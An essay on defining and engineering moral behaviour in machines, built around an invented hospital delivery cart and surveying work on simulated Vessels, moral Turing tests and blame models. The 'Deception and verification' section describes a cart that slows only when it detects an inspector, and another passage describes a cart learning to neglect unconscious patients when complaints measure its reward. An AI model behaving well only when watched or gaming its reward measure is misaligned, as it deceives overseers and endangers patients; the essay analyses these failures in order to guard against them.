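Evolutionary biologists have long defined altruism without reference to motives. They call behaviour altruistic if it raises another organism's fitness, roughly its expected number of surviving offspring, while lowering the actor's own. A honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder counts as an altruist under this definition, whether or not it cared about the hive.

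Whether an act lowers the bee's fitness depends on what its fitness would have been if it had not acted, which a biologist has to estimate. A definition of moral behaviour for machines needs a similar comparison. If a cart stops beside a fallen patient because its round ends there, it doesn't give up or change anything by stopping.

The biological definition of altruism won't transfer to machines unchanged, because they have no offspring. Engineers would need to measure something else that a machine gives up, such as battery charge or time, which they could vary in tests. The definition also isn't a moral standard. Most people would admire a parent who goes hungry to feed a child, but the parent may be protecting their own reproductive fitness and so wouldn't count as an altruist in the biological sense.

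Simulated agents can look altruistic too. In *When you teach robots to be 'ethical', they turn into penguins*, Geere reports on simple agents that Headleand programmed to reach a power source before their energy ran out. The agents huddled around it. Those nearest to it stayed calm, while those at the edge swerved and tried to push in. A few appeared to sacrifice themselves to save others. Headleand said that the agents could sometimes appear ethical to an observer and that this was enough for a simulation, but he did not claim that they were ethical.

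Judging moral behaviour by how it looks to an observer is enough for a film, where the audience's impression is the product. In his thesis, Headleand showed people videos of simulated characters, some programmed with ethical motivation and some without. He reports that the approach produced visibly ethical behaviour "beyond chance accuracy". In another experiment, giving the characters emotional states made their ethical behaviour more believable. An animator can use this effect, but a hospital should be wary of it. If a display of emotion makes conduct seem more ethical, a viewer's impression is partly a response to the display, so an assessor who wants to know whether patients got help should measure the help they received.

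### Acting as if moral

Allen and colleagues want machines that act "as if" they were moral agents, and they set a stricter standard for this than a viewer's impression. They note that people call a chess computer good if it wins and a robot vacuum cleaner good if it cleans floors with little supervision. Moral behaviour has no such clear task specification, but they still want to be confident that a machine working away from its owner will satisfy the appropriate norms, which they consider more than ordinary product safety.

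Their aim concerns behaviour, but they don't think simple behavioural rules will achieve it. A machine that unknowingly causes harm may be as blameless as a toaster that catches fire, but its blamelessness doesn't help the person it harmed. They conclude that a complex machine has to take account of possible harm and choose its actions accordingly. They judge success in the behaviour layer, but expect that achieving it will also require the interpretation and decision-making layers.

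### The moral Turing test

One way to check whether a machine acts as if it were moral is to compare it with people. In 2000 Colin Allen and colleagues discussed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its answers from a person's. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, describe the test as checking whether a machine acts at least according to the standards that human society normally accepts. It is supposed to measure morally correct action rather than skill with words.

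Imitating people is too low a standard because, as Gerdes and Øhrstrøm point out, a machine could pass the test while being as fallible as a human. It could also fail by behaving too well, if the judge recognised it by its unusual patience. They therefore favour a comparative version, also from the 2000 paper, that tests which of two agents unfailingly behaves better across a range of morally relevant situations.

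Gerdes and Øhrstrøm acknowledge that this definition will not satisfy many philosophers. Aristotle distinguished being good from merely acting well, and Kant held that an action's moral worth depends on the reason for it. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm give the practical reply that inner states may matter, but we can inspect only performance, in people as well as in robots.

The comparative test has an advantage over a fixed threshold because it shows what the realistic alternative would have done. If human porters push trolleys past patients at 0.9 metres per second, a cart that occasionally reaches 0.7 may be an improvement. But the comparison still requires a standard, because a judge can't say which agent behaved better without some idea of what counts as better.

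### Coeckelbergh's account of appearance

Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, relies even more on appearance. He argues that people praise and blame others based on how they appear, never by inspecting their minds, and that even a court has to infer a defendant's state of mind from outward signs. He proposes treating machines the same way. If a robot appears to have the capacities that people expect of a moral agent, such as free will and rational choice, they are justified in ascribing "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to it, and they may remain agnostic about what is going on inside it.

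He denies that this makes every ascription equally good. Some reconstructions of an event are more adequate than others, and people should ascribe responsibility in proportion to the features that appear. Virtual responsibility would justify only virtual punishment, and he doubts that even this would benefit society. In 2009 he thought that no existing robot appeared to be a moral agent, and that until one did, people should blame robots' users and designers for bad results.

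Neither Coeckelbergh's account nor Floridi and Sanders's requires access to minds, but a builder would need to record different things for each. Floridi and Sanders use observables such as speed or patients' well-being, for which a machine's looks are irrelevant. Coeckelbergh considers whether a machine seems human to the people who deal with it. Suppose two carts stop at the same distance from a patient and call the same nurse, but one also has a face that looks worried. Both carts would get the same verdict under Floridi and Sanders's threshold, while on Coeckelbergh's account the worried-looking cart might come closer to virtual moral agency. His account may well predict how patients will treat the two carts, but it is a weak basis for approving either, since he says himself that designers can give a machine any appearance they like.

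Coeckelbergh also objects that people decide what counts as a system, although Floridi and Sanders hope to describe agents without putting human beings at the centre. A builder should take this objection seriously. In the hospital, someone has to decide whether "the cart" includes the dispatch software that sent the command to speed up. The speeding at moment 3 is the cart's doing if the software is excluded, but the fault may lie in a scheduling program if it is included.

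### Good results by accident

Luck will sometimes count as moral behaviour under an observer-based definition. Suppose a worn bearing jams one of the cart's wheels just short of the patient. The log shows a smooth stop at a safe distance, so the cart meets the definition.

The verdict is correct for that one event, because the cart did not hit the patient, but it would be a mistake to expect the same result tomorrow. The threshold already gives some protection against this mistake, since the cart has to stay within the tolerance throughout the period, and a jammed wheel is unlikely to produce a month of good stops. An observer can also check whether the cart stops when the corridor is empty. If it does, the original stop had nothing to do with the patient.

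The fixed rule in the cart's controller will produce good stops for years, even though the controller does not understand what a patient is. Someone who thinks moral behaviour must come from moral reasons will regard those stops as luck. The three-layer approach can accept most of this objection because it assigns reasons to the interpretation and decision layers and does not infer them from the stops.

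### Who observes, and what they record

A more serious objection is that the verdict depends on the observer. Allen and colleagues mention search engines that collect legally private data without the user's knowledge. The user sees only good results and so misses the violation that an auditor who can read the network traffic sees on every search.

Naming the observer partly solves the problem, because the two verdicts no longer conflict. The same behaviour can be acceptable as far as a user can see and unacceptable to an auditor who reads the traffic, and the auditor's verdict is based on more information. But somebody still chooses the level of observation, and a manufacturer has an interest in choosing one at which its product looks good. The people the machine affects, or someone acting for them, should therefore have a say in what goes into the log.

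No list of observables will ever be complete. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm discuss the logician Arthur Prior, who thought that a person's true obligation would follow automatically from complete knowledge of the situation and the moral rules, which nobody has. They conclude that engineers should aim for a restricted domain, and that there will probably always be a special case outside it in which the machine fails. A definition of moral behaviour should therefore include the domain it covers, such as hospital corridors.

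The standard varies too. Davenport proposes asking whether an individual act fits the moral norms of the group, rather than whether the agent is moral. He admits that groups overlap and that their norms conflict and change over time. On a ward, the nurses may want the cart to wait for anyone who needs help, while the surgeons want the blood delivered without delay. His proposal makes the question easier to test, but the hospital still has to decide whose norms the test will use.

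### The designer's view

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) distinguish the user's level of abstraction from the designer's. They picture an artificial agent as controlled by a table, which may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. Even an agent with an unmodifiable table might pass for a moral agent to a user. The designer, however, can see the table, and they argue that at this level such an agent is clearly different from a human being and is not a moral agent. They hold the designer fully responsible for its behaviour.

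They also hold that an agent's designer would retain strong moral responsibility even if the agent could modify its whole table and had machine versions of learning and intentionality that met Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

Floridi and Sanders can accept much of this. In their own account, Menace stops being an agent once an observer can see inside the boxes. Since they separate accountability from responsibility, they can also say that a machine is the source of a harm for which its designer is responsible. The remaining disagreement is over whether the user's or the designer's level should count when the two conflict. The public can't read the code, so it has only the user's level. A builder always has the designer's level as well and can't escape blame by adopting the user's. From the table of speeds in the worked example, a builder can see that something went wrong at moment 3, but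 has to open up the cart to find the cause.

### Deception and verification

A machine may also behave well only while someone is watching. Suppose the cart's software slows the cart whenever it detects an inspector's badge. The logs from inspections will then show no speeding. A programmer could have written this rule, or a learning system could have picked it up if it was penalised for speeding only during inspections, so the behaviour does not require any intent to deceive.

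Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that the risk of deception is a good reason to abandon the test. They say a machine can pass a test that rewards imitation by deceiving the judge or by reasoning badly, and that such a test may also accept worse conduct than the machine is capable of. They propose verification instead, in which designers make the system transparent and explicitly represent how it uses norms to make decisions, so that an assessor can tell in advance how it will behave.

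The case against imitation is convincing, but the threshold test does not require imitation. A cart passes if it stays at or below 0.5 metres per second, even if it is nothing like a porter. Deception is a problem for this test only if the machine can tell when it is being recorded, so hidden and continuous logging would help. Such logging would still not reveal a rule that applies only in a situation the log has never covered.

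Verification could find such a rule before anyone was hurt, which is a strong argument for using it where possible. But it requires norms that someone can read, and a large neural network may not have any in readable form. It also can't replace the log, because a cart whose program provably slows down near people can still hit them if its distance sensor is dirty. In Floridi and Sanders's terms, verification adds the program's internal states to the observables, so a builder can compare them with the log. If the program's instruction is to slow down but the corridor camera records 0.7 metres per second, the fault is probably somewhere between the two.

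### A checklist for writing the definition

Anyone who writes an observer-based definition has six things to specify. The examples continue the invented case of the cart.

- Name the observer, and say what access that observer has. A corridor camera run by the hospital is a better choice than the cart's own log, which would be wrong whenever the cart's sensors were.
- List the observables with their units, and state where the system begins and ends. Include omissions, such as calls for help that got no response. Readings every ten seconds are too sparse for a cart that covers 12 metres in that time, so the log should record its highest speed between readings.
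- State the standard in words, and say whose it is. "No faster than 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre of a person, as agreed by the ward staff and the patients' representatives" is clear enough to dispute.
- Set the threshold and the tolerance before anyone sees the data. If the tolerance is a rate, say what the rate is a fraction of. Treat a collision separately, so that a thousand polite passes can't outweigh it.
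- Fix the period and the setting. A month that includes night shifts and an emergency will reveal more than a quiet afternoon, and the verdict expires when the hospital changes the cart's software or moves it to another ward.
- Choose a comparison case. It could be a human porter on the same route, the same cart with its person detector switched off, or an empty corridor. If the cart drives in the same way with the detector off, its good record owes nothing to the detector.

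## Building the behaviour layer

To act in ways that count as moral, a machine needs a sensor that registers something that matters to others, an action that affects them, and a link between the two. The link may be a wire, a line of code, or a set of numbers that training has adjusted.

The hospital cart fails in a different way without each of them. If it has no sensor for people, it drives into the patient. If its brakes and alarm don't work, it detects the patient but keeps rolling. If the sensor and brakes work but nothing connects them, the camera records the patient but the cart doesn't stop. That last failure would be especially awkward for the manufacturer, because the detection would be in the cart's log.

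### Vessels

The simplest worked example of such a link is the Vessel, a simulated robot that Headleand, ap Cenydd and Teahan based on Braitenberg's vehicles. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described these vehicles in 1984 as thought experiments. In the one he called "love", each of two light sensors slows the wheel on its own side. A lamp on the left slows the left wheel, so the vehicle turns left towards it. As the vehicle gets closer, both wheels slow until it stops beside the lamp.

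*Towards ethical robots* covers two configurations of the Vessel, egoism and altruism. Headleand's thesis adds two more and gives survival figures. Each Vessel runs on a battery that it can charge only near a lamp. It also carries a light of its own, which shines blue for pleasure and red for pain. The colour shows the Vessel's welfare, V, which runs from −1 to +1:

V = 0.5 × (R − d)/(R − r) + (p − 0.5) − b

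Here *d* is the distance to the lamp, *R* is the greatest distance at which the Vessel can charge, and *r* is the distance within which the lamp gives its full benefit. The battery level *p* runs from 0 to 1, and *b* is 0.5 if another Vessel has just hit this one and 0 otherwise. The thesis prints the top of the fraction as d − r, which would make welfare rise as the Vessel moved away from the lamp. The version above fits Headleand's description and gives the welfare of 1 that he shows for Vessels right beside a lamp. If a Vessel is halfway between *r* and *R*, has a battery level of 0.6 and has just been hit, its welfare is 0.25 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.15 and it glows slightly red.

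Headleand builds the four types by adding connections:

- The egoism Vessel has only the "love" wiring. It drives to the nearest lamp and stays there, even if it is blocking a Vessel whose battery is about to run out.
- The hedonism Vessel also has bump sensors wired to its motors. A knock from behind drives it forward, a knock from the side turns it away, and a knock from the front makes it reverse.
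- The utilitarianism Vessel adds a colour sensor, which Headleand calls an empathy sensor. Red light speeds up the motors and blue light slows them. In the simulation, the sensor reads the average welfare of all Vessels within five units, and each one's weight is 1 minus its distance divided by five. The Vessel's own light counts too and, at distance zero, has the greatest weight.
- The altruism Vessel has a shield that hides its own light from its empathy sensor. In the simulation, it also ignores any neighbour whose welfare is above zero.

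### The Vessels that sacrificed themselves

Headleand put 15 Vessels of one type into a simulated square world, 26 units on each side, with one, two or three lamps. He ran each combination of Vessel type and number of lamps 200 times, for 10,000 time steps per run. The table gives the average number of survivors. Its last column shows the results for a later design that combines altruism with egoism.

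| Lamps | Egoism | Hedonism | Utilitarianism | Altruism | Altruism with a self-preservation switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.2 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Two | 8.8 | 10.7 | 12.2 | 6.3 | 14.2 |
| Three | 9.0 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 14.8 |

The altruism Vessels did worst. Their tracks show them driving away from the lamp when a neighbour in need came near, then running out of power before they could get back. These sacrifices would count as altruism in the biologists' sense only if they helped others. Some individuals may have survived because another Vessel made room, but as a group the altruists fared worse than the egoists, which never made room.

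Egoists died mostly from congestion, because they shut one another out or met head-on and could not move. A single lamp gave enough light for nearly everyone, since the design in the last column kept 14 of 15 Vessels alive with one. Tripling the number of lamps saved fewer than two more egoists.

A hedonist Vessel can't detect another Vessel's need, but the hedonist community did much better than the egoist one. A knock from behind usually comes from a Vessel that can't reach the lamp, so the hedonist makes room for it by moving away. A sensor may therefore be good enough if it registers something that usually accompanies another's need. With this sensor, though, a Vessel that waited its turn without pushing would get nothing.

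Headleand compared the Vessels with normative theory (theory about how one ought to act) by checking each type's conduct against a one-line specification. An egoist should follow its own interest, a hedonist should seek pleasure and avoid pain, a utilitarian should serve the greater good, and an altruist should serve others. He judged that all four conformed "on a very simple level". This is a reasonable test for the behaviour layer, but it doesn't show that a Vessel applies the theory. A utilitarian is supposed to prefer the action that produces the most welfare, but the utilitarianism Vessel never compares actions, because red light just makes its motors turn faster.

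He also suggested that the altruists' deaths seem to support philosophers who call altruism destructive. His next experiment weakens that reading. He added a relay that disconnects the empathy sensor whenever the Vessel's own welfare falls below zero, and the average number of survivors with one lamp rose from 4.9 to 14.1. Moving the threshold by 0.3 in either direction lowered that average by 0.9 to 1.5. The earlier deaths seem to have had more to do with the lack of this relay than with altruism.

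### Evolving the link

Headleand chose every connection in these Vessels himself, including the ones that led to self-sacrifice, instead of evolving them. In the thesis he only proposes a way to evolve Vessels, in which builders would randomly vary the wiring of individual Vessels, select those that behave well and copy their wiring into the next generation.

Other researchers have let strategies compete over many generations. Cardoso and Pereira, in *Simulation as a Method of Ethics*, discuss simulations based on evolutionary game theory, in which simple agents gain or lose points according to how they and others act. Some agents can recognise intentions, make commitments and accept apologies, and researchers use the simulations to explore how these abilities help stable cooperation emerge. Selection favours whatever scores well, so the designer's table of gains and losses shapes the agents'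 behaviour much as wiring does in a Vessel.

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, used language models as the agents in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. The agents gather plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children. Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents also care about their family, reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others, and universal agents care about everyone. The table shows the number of runs in which each type had at least one member alive at step 80.

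| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selfishness does badly in every setting. The totals broadly support this, with universal agents surviving in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish agents in 4. But in the baseline, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. Zhou and colleagues also say that universal agents lead when judging others takes a lot of effort, citing the setting with less time to communicate, but reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones there. Each setting had four runs, so one different outcome could change the order.

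The experiment doesn't show how a machine could acquire moral conduct. The prompt gives each agent its moral type at the start, children inherit their parents' type unchanged, and the agents don't learn by reward. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents are following instructions and that only the rise and fall of the types is emergent.

Their validation tests may be more useful to a builder. They asked another language model to infer each agent's type from its behaviour, and it was right 89 per cent of the time. Without the agents' memory module, the figure fell to 78 per cent, and without any of the added modules it fell to 67 per cent. An instruction in a prompt can evidently serve as a link, but here it worked much more reliably when the agent also had a memory and checked its plans.

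### Rewarding cooperative conduct

In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. Braitenberg imagined a vehicle that does something similar. As Headleand describes it, the vehicle learns which of its actions provoke reactions from other vehicles, then favours or avoids those actions, and so picks up a code of conduct from its neighbours.

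One way to reward cooperation is to give the machine a share in what happens to others:

reward = own gain + w × others' gain

The weight *w* sets how much others count in the reward. Suppose the cart loses 4 points for the time it spends waiting for a patient to clear the corridor, and the patient loses 6 points if the cart pushes past. Waiting earns −4 and pushing past earns −6*w*, so waiting is better only if *w* is more than two-thirds. A cart trained to maximise this reward should push past at a weight of 0.5 and wait at 0.7. The engineer who sets the weight is therefore making a moral choice, even if nobody on the design team describes it as one.

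Training by reward also requires someone to measure how much others gain. If the hospital used complaints as the measure, the cart could learn to be careful around patients who complain and careless around those who are unconscious. The reward formula would be the same, and the average reward might still look excellent. Some designs also train machines with explicit moral reasons, which takes them into the decision layer.

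### Fixing safety by design

The older approach is to make the harmful action impossible. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues describe designers removing unethical actions from the set a machine can choose from. One of their examples is a vehicle fitted with roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which blocks actions it classes as unethical. Headleand compares the governor to the valves that keep a steam engine within safe limits.

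A fixed limit is easier to guarantee than a trained habit and is probably the best choice for a product with a narrow job, but it becomes harder to rely on as the environment becomes more open. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues imagine a robotic floor cleaner whose manufacturer can't guarantee that it will never push a toddler down the stairs. They see no ethical problem in selling it with a clear label, for use under supervision. But they think it is too late to rely on fixed limits everywhere, partly because regulators would have to keep unpredictable learning algorithms out of every ethically significant decision.

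### Whose decision produces compliance

Dyrkolbotn and colleagues replace Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents with one based on what an outsider can establish. An implicit agent complies because its designers have ruled out the alternatives, whereas an explicit agent's compliance depends on its own decisions, so nobody can guarantee it.

The formal version begins with *A*, the set of actions open to the machine at a given moment. *G*β is the set of actions that an outside standard permits, and *G*α is the set that the machine itself treats as permitted. *C* is the set of actions that would count as evidence of a defect, because the manufacturer has promised they won't happen. No action can belong to both *C* and *G*β.

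A machine is implicitly ethical if it meets three conditions:

- The outside standard treats all the actions in *G*α as ethically equivalent.
- *C* consists of exactly the actions outside *G*α.
- Every action in *G*α is also in *G*β.

It is explicitly ethical if it meets three others:

- If it permits an action, it also permits every action that the outside standard treats as equivalent.
- If it treats two actions as equivalent, the outside standard either permits both or forbids both.
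- At least one action is forbidden by the standard but is not in *C*.

A machine cannot be both implicitly and explicitly ethical. An explicitly ethical machine must have at least one forbidden action available to it that is not a defect, whereas in an implicitly ethical machine every available forbidden action is a defect.

Suppose the hospital cart can wait beside the patient, call a nurse, drive on, or run the patient over. The hospital's standard permits only waiting and calling and treats them as equivalent, and the cart sorts its options the same way. If the manufacturer promises only that the cart will never run anyone over, driving on is forbidden but isn't a defect, and the cart is explicitly ethical. Adding a promise that it will never abandon an injured patient makes the same cart, with the same software, implicitly ethical. A manufacturer that could guarantee this might decline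 to, which would change the cart's classification. This would be true even if, as Dyrkolbotn and colleagues could reply, an honest manufacturer promises only what it can guarantee.

Another weakness of the definition is that a completely opaque machine qualifies as an explicit ethical agent if its manufacturer has promised little enough. When nobody can find any pattern in how a machine sorts its actions, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues treat *G*α as empty and assume that the machine's groupings match the outside standard's, so the first two conditions for explicit agency hold automatically. They clearly don't intend this, because elsewhere they say that a learning algorithm whose behaviour no ethical theory explains is not an explicit ethical agent. They also call the formal version of the definition preliminary.

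Their informal test works better. It requires that a theory of ethical action partly predict what the machine does, better than any known rival, and that the machine's makers be unable to guarantee that it will always comply. A cart trained by reward could easily fall between the two kinds, with no guarantee from its designers and no theory that explains its choices. Its buyer could not then hold the designers to a guarantee or examine how the cart decided.

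### How the layer goes wrong

Behaviour without interpretation depends on the conditions its designer had in mind. The empathy sensor responds to red light, which is a good indicator of pain in a world where only suffering Vessels are red. If a red exit sign were placed above the lamp, the Vessels near it would become restless and might leave a place that nobody else needed. A better colour sensor would not fix this, because the Vessel cannot represent the difference between an exit sign and a neighbouring Vessel.

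For the same reason, the layer can't distinguish helping from an accident. When a Vessel drives off, another may take its place and survive, or the place may stay empty. The Vessel doesn't detect which happens, and its wiring would have moved it the same way in either case. Good outcomes can count under an observer-based standard even though the machine has no means of aiming for them.

People who watch such machines tend to attribute thoughts and character traits to them. In Headleand's video experiments, which showed simulated crowds of characters more elaborate than the Vessels, one viewer wrote that a character had gone to help another "but changed his mind". Viewers also saw bravery and indecision that nobody had designed. People can also miss ethical programming that is there. When Headleand asked 78 people to identify a crowd that he had programmed to be egoistic, 48 got it right and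 26 took it for the control crowd, which had no ethical programming.

The layer also has no means of giving reasons for its behaviour. An engineer can explain a single Vessel's movement from its wiring diagram, although Headleand warns that behaviour becomes almost impossible to predict as designers add subsystems. After reward training, there may be no readable diagram. Adding a program that states reasons would not solve the problem. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues point out that different ethical theories can recommend the same action, so the program could produce a respectable reason unrelated to what the machine did. To find out why a cart drove past a patient, they would trace the causes of its movement. In a cart with only this layer, those causes run from the sensor through the link to the wheels.

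## Building the interpretation layer

The interpretation layer has to turn the hospital cart's sensor readings into claims such as "this person is hurt" and "that cart hit them". "Interpretation" covers three jobs, and a machine may do one well and another badly:

- Noticing what matters means picking out the morally relevant features of a situation. The patient's bleeding head is one, and the colour of their slippers isn't.
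- Judging conduct means deciding whether another agent did something wrong and how far it is to blame.
- Applying a norm means working out what a rule requires in a case its author didn't foresee. If a ward rule forbids leaving an injured patient unattended, the cart has to decide whether another cart parked a metre away counts as attending.

All three jobs draw on the same four prerequisites, but they use them differently.

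| Job | Knowledge of norms | Model of cause and effect | Theory of mind | Way of valuing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters | Which features the ward's norms mention | What may happen next if nobody helps | Whether the patient is frightened or confused | Why a hurt person matters more than a dropped bag |
| Judging conduct | Which norm the agent broke | Who brought about the harm | What the agent knew and wanted | How bad the harm was |
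| Applying a norm | The rule and any rules that compete with it | Whether an action would serve the rule's purpose | What the rule's author wanted | What the rule protects |

Theory of mind is probably the hardest of the four to supply. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes several accounts of how people do it. These include "theory-theory", in which people store general theories about how others think, and "simulation theory", in which they run their own reasoning with the other person's beliefs and desires. Cuzzolin recommends that a machine start by simulating others with its own reasoning and revise its model of them as it gains experience. This should work well when a cart simulates another of the same make and badly when it simulates a patient with dementia. He also reports that most researchers are sceptical about theory of mind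 in large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text), which have failed standard tests after trivial changes. Some of that evidence concerns older models such as GPT-4o.

### Noticing what matters

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call this ability moral sensitivity. They criticise most tests of language models for spelling out the morally relevant facts, so that the model doesn't have to notice them. Someone who comes across an injured person in the street, by contrast, has to recognise that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't.

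The researchers ran two experiments on models from 2024 and early 2025. In the first, 590 people compared pairs of answers to 12 published scenarios. The answers came from six language models and from members of the public, and the researchers used only the best human answer for each scenario. Four of the six models beat the public at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any of the five skills tested. The margins were small. GPT-4o had the largest lead, equivalent to winning about 58 per cent of its comparisons with a human answer.

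For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios that hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at finding those features. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should still test its cart on raw corridor footage, because a written summary that begins "an injured patient is lying on the floor" already picks out the relevant feature.

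*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) calls merely detecting moral content a low bar. The paper reports training six probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect different moral concerns such as harm, unfairness and betrayal. The six signals overlapped but did not merge into a single "moral" signal. A cart built on such a model might therefore be able to report that something is harmful, not just that it is wrong. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it when it answers.

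### Learning by watching

A machine also needs some source for its view that injuries are bad. Engineers can write the values in, but Balkenius and colleagues would have a robot learn them by watching two others interact. In their main example, Agent 1 hits Agent 2 while the robot looks on. The learning has four parts:

1. The robot detects Agent 2's reaction from the pitch of a cry, a facial expression, a posture or even the widening of the pupils.
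2. It gives the reaction a value, counting hope and relief as positive and fear and frustration as negative. It learns from the difference between the value it expected and the value it observed. If it expected −0.2 and observed −0.8, the difference is −0.6.
3. It matches the blow to its own motor command for hitting, so that it learns as if it had struck Agent 2 itself. The value it assigns to hitting falls.
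4. It uses the agents' movements to work out who caused the reaction.

Movement can reveal a good deal. Balkenius and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched animations of a cylinder, a cone and a dangerous fireball, and chose which of two actions was worse. A model based on physical factors such as force, distance and contact predicted 80 per cent of their choices.

The robot would infer goals with a generative model, B = G(s, φ), where *B* is the behaviour, *s* is the visible situation and *φ* stands for hidden settings, including the agent's goal. The robot sees *B* and *s* and searches for the *φ* that would have produced *B* in that situation. Suppose the cart that knocked the patient down was driving straight towards the lift. The goal of reaching the lift explains its path, so the robot has no reason to suppose it was aiming at the patient. If the cart had turned sharply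 towards the patient, the robot would need a different explanation.

Balkenius and colleagues outline this design but don't report a test of it. A robot could also learn the wrong lesson from the same scene. They mention a classic experiment in which children who had watched someone attack a doll were more likely to attack it themselves. Balkenius and colleagues also leave open whether the robot should value Agent 2 less for being hit, or more, to compensate, and they say that both happen. A ward robot that gave less weight to patients who often fall would be dangerous, so its designers should settle this themselves and not leave it to learning.

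### How one agent judges another

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, take the opposite approach and write the values and rules in explicitly. An agent uses their process both to choose its own actions and to judge those of others. The process has four stages:

- In the awareness stage, the agent turns the state of the world into beliefs and desires.
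- In the evaluation stage, it works out which actions would satisfy a desire and which it is able to perform.
- In the goodness stage, it identifies the moral actions from two kinds of stored knowledge. A value support ties an action in a certain situation to a value, as giving to a poor person supports generosity. A moral rule attaches a label to an action or a value, as in "killing a human is immoral".
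- In the rightness stage, it applies ethical principles, which weigh up what is wanted, possible and moral. The agent ranks its principles, and the action that does best under that ranking is the rightful one.

Goodness and rightness are separate stages because an act can be bad in general but acceptable in the circumstances, as when a starving orphan steals an apple.

In another example, A is hiding in B's house, and C, who wants to kill A, asks B where A is. B's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie. Telling the truth breaks the first rule, lying breaks the second, and refusing to answer breaks neither. Refusing is also the only option that satisfies all three of B's ethical principles, so it is the rightful action.

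To judge someone else, the agent runs the process and checks whether the other's action is among the results. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgement by how much the judge knows:

- In a blind judgement, the judge knows only what the other agent did, and uses its own beliefs, values and principles.
- In a partially informed judgement, it also knows the other's situation (its beliefs, desires and available actions), its moral values and rules, or its ethical principles. It substitutes what it knows and uses its own material for the rest.
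- In a fully informed judgement, it substitutes everything and so reruns the other agent's whole process.

They demonstrate the difference with a program about Robin Hood. Robin believes that only Paul is poor, so his rightful action is to give to Paul, although he would rather rob the rich. Little John gives to Peter. Judging blind, Robin finds this unethical. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Cointe and colleagues substitute these beliefs for Robin's, Robin finds the same gift ethical.

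The program has two gaps. Cointe and colleagues entered Robin's beliefs by hand because they had not implemented the function that produces beliefs from the world. The blind test also classes as unethical any action that isn't the judge's own top choice, so Robin would have called Little John unethical just for waiting. A ward would need a further verdict for conduct that is acceptable but not ideal. The general model allows for one, because it checks separately whether an action is moral and whether it is rightful.

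### Judging the other cart

Suppose a linen cart knocked the patient down and decided to keep driving, and the blood cart has to judge that decision. The details in the table are invented.

| What the blood cart knows | What it substitutes | Its verdict on the linen cart |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the linen cart drove into the patient | Nothing | Wrong, because the blood cart could see the patient and would have stopped |
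| The linen cart's sensor reported an empty corridor | The linen cart's beliefs | Acceptable, because driving on is right in an empty corridor |
| The linen cart has a duty to keep a fire exit clear | Its moral rules | Depends on whether stopping would have blocked the exit |
| The linen cart ranks punctuality above caution | Its ethical principles | Acceptable by that ranking, though not by the blood cart's own |
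| All of this | Everything | Shows whether the linen cart acted on its own values |

More information doesn't always produce a better verdict. A cart that acted faithfully on vicious values would pass the fully informed check, because that check measures conformity to the cart's own values. A hospital will usually want to combine the linen cart's beliefs with the hospital's norms. An agent whose role gives it special duties is an exception. Cointe and colleagues point out that people judge a physician by the medical code.

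### What blame adds

Deciding that an action was wrong doesn't settle how far the agent is to blame for it. Malle and two colleagues set out a model of how people make that second judgement in 2014. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, and Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, both summarise it. The judge works through these questions:

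1. Did something violate a norm?
2. Did this agent cause it?
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were its reasons? Selfish or vengeful reasons increase the blame, while self-defence or a greater good usually reduces it.
5. If not, could the agent have prevented it? This depends on whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it was able to.

New evidence can move the judge from question 5 back to question 4, or the other way.

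For the linen cart, the answer to the first two questions is yes. Nothing suggests that it aimed at the patient, so the blood cart next considers what the linen cart could have prevented. Suppose the linen cart was travelling at 1.2 metres per second when the patient stepped out of a doorway half a metre ahead, and that it can brake at 1 metre per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 0.72 metres, so it could not have stopped in time. At 0.5 metres per second, it would have needed only about 13 centimetres. Whether the linen cart is to blame therefore depends on whether it was obliged to slow down near doorways, which the blood cart cannot determine from camera footage.

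Many useful verdicts need no information about motives. The blood cart can report that the patient is hurt, that the linen cart caused the injury and that the linen cart was speeding. It can also report that the linen cart could have stopped, if it has enough data on that cart's brakes and sensors. It may need to know what the linen cart believed, but a belief that the corridor is empty isn't a motive. It needs information about motives to say that the linen cart hit the patient on purpose or had a good reason. Assigning blame also requires this information, if only to rule out intent. A sensible design would let the cart report the facts and leave blame to an investigator.

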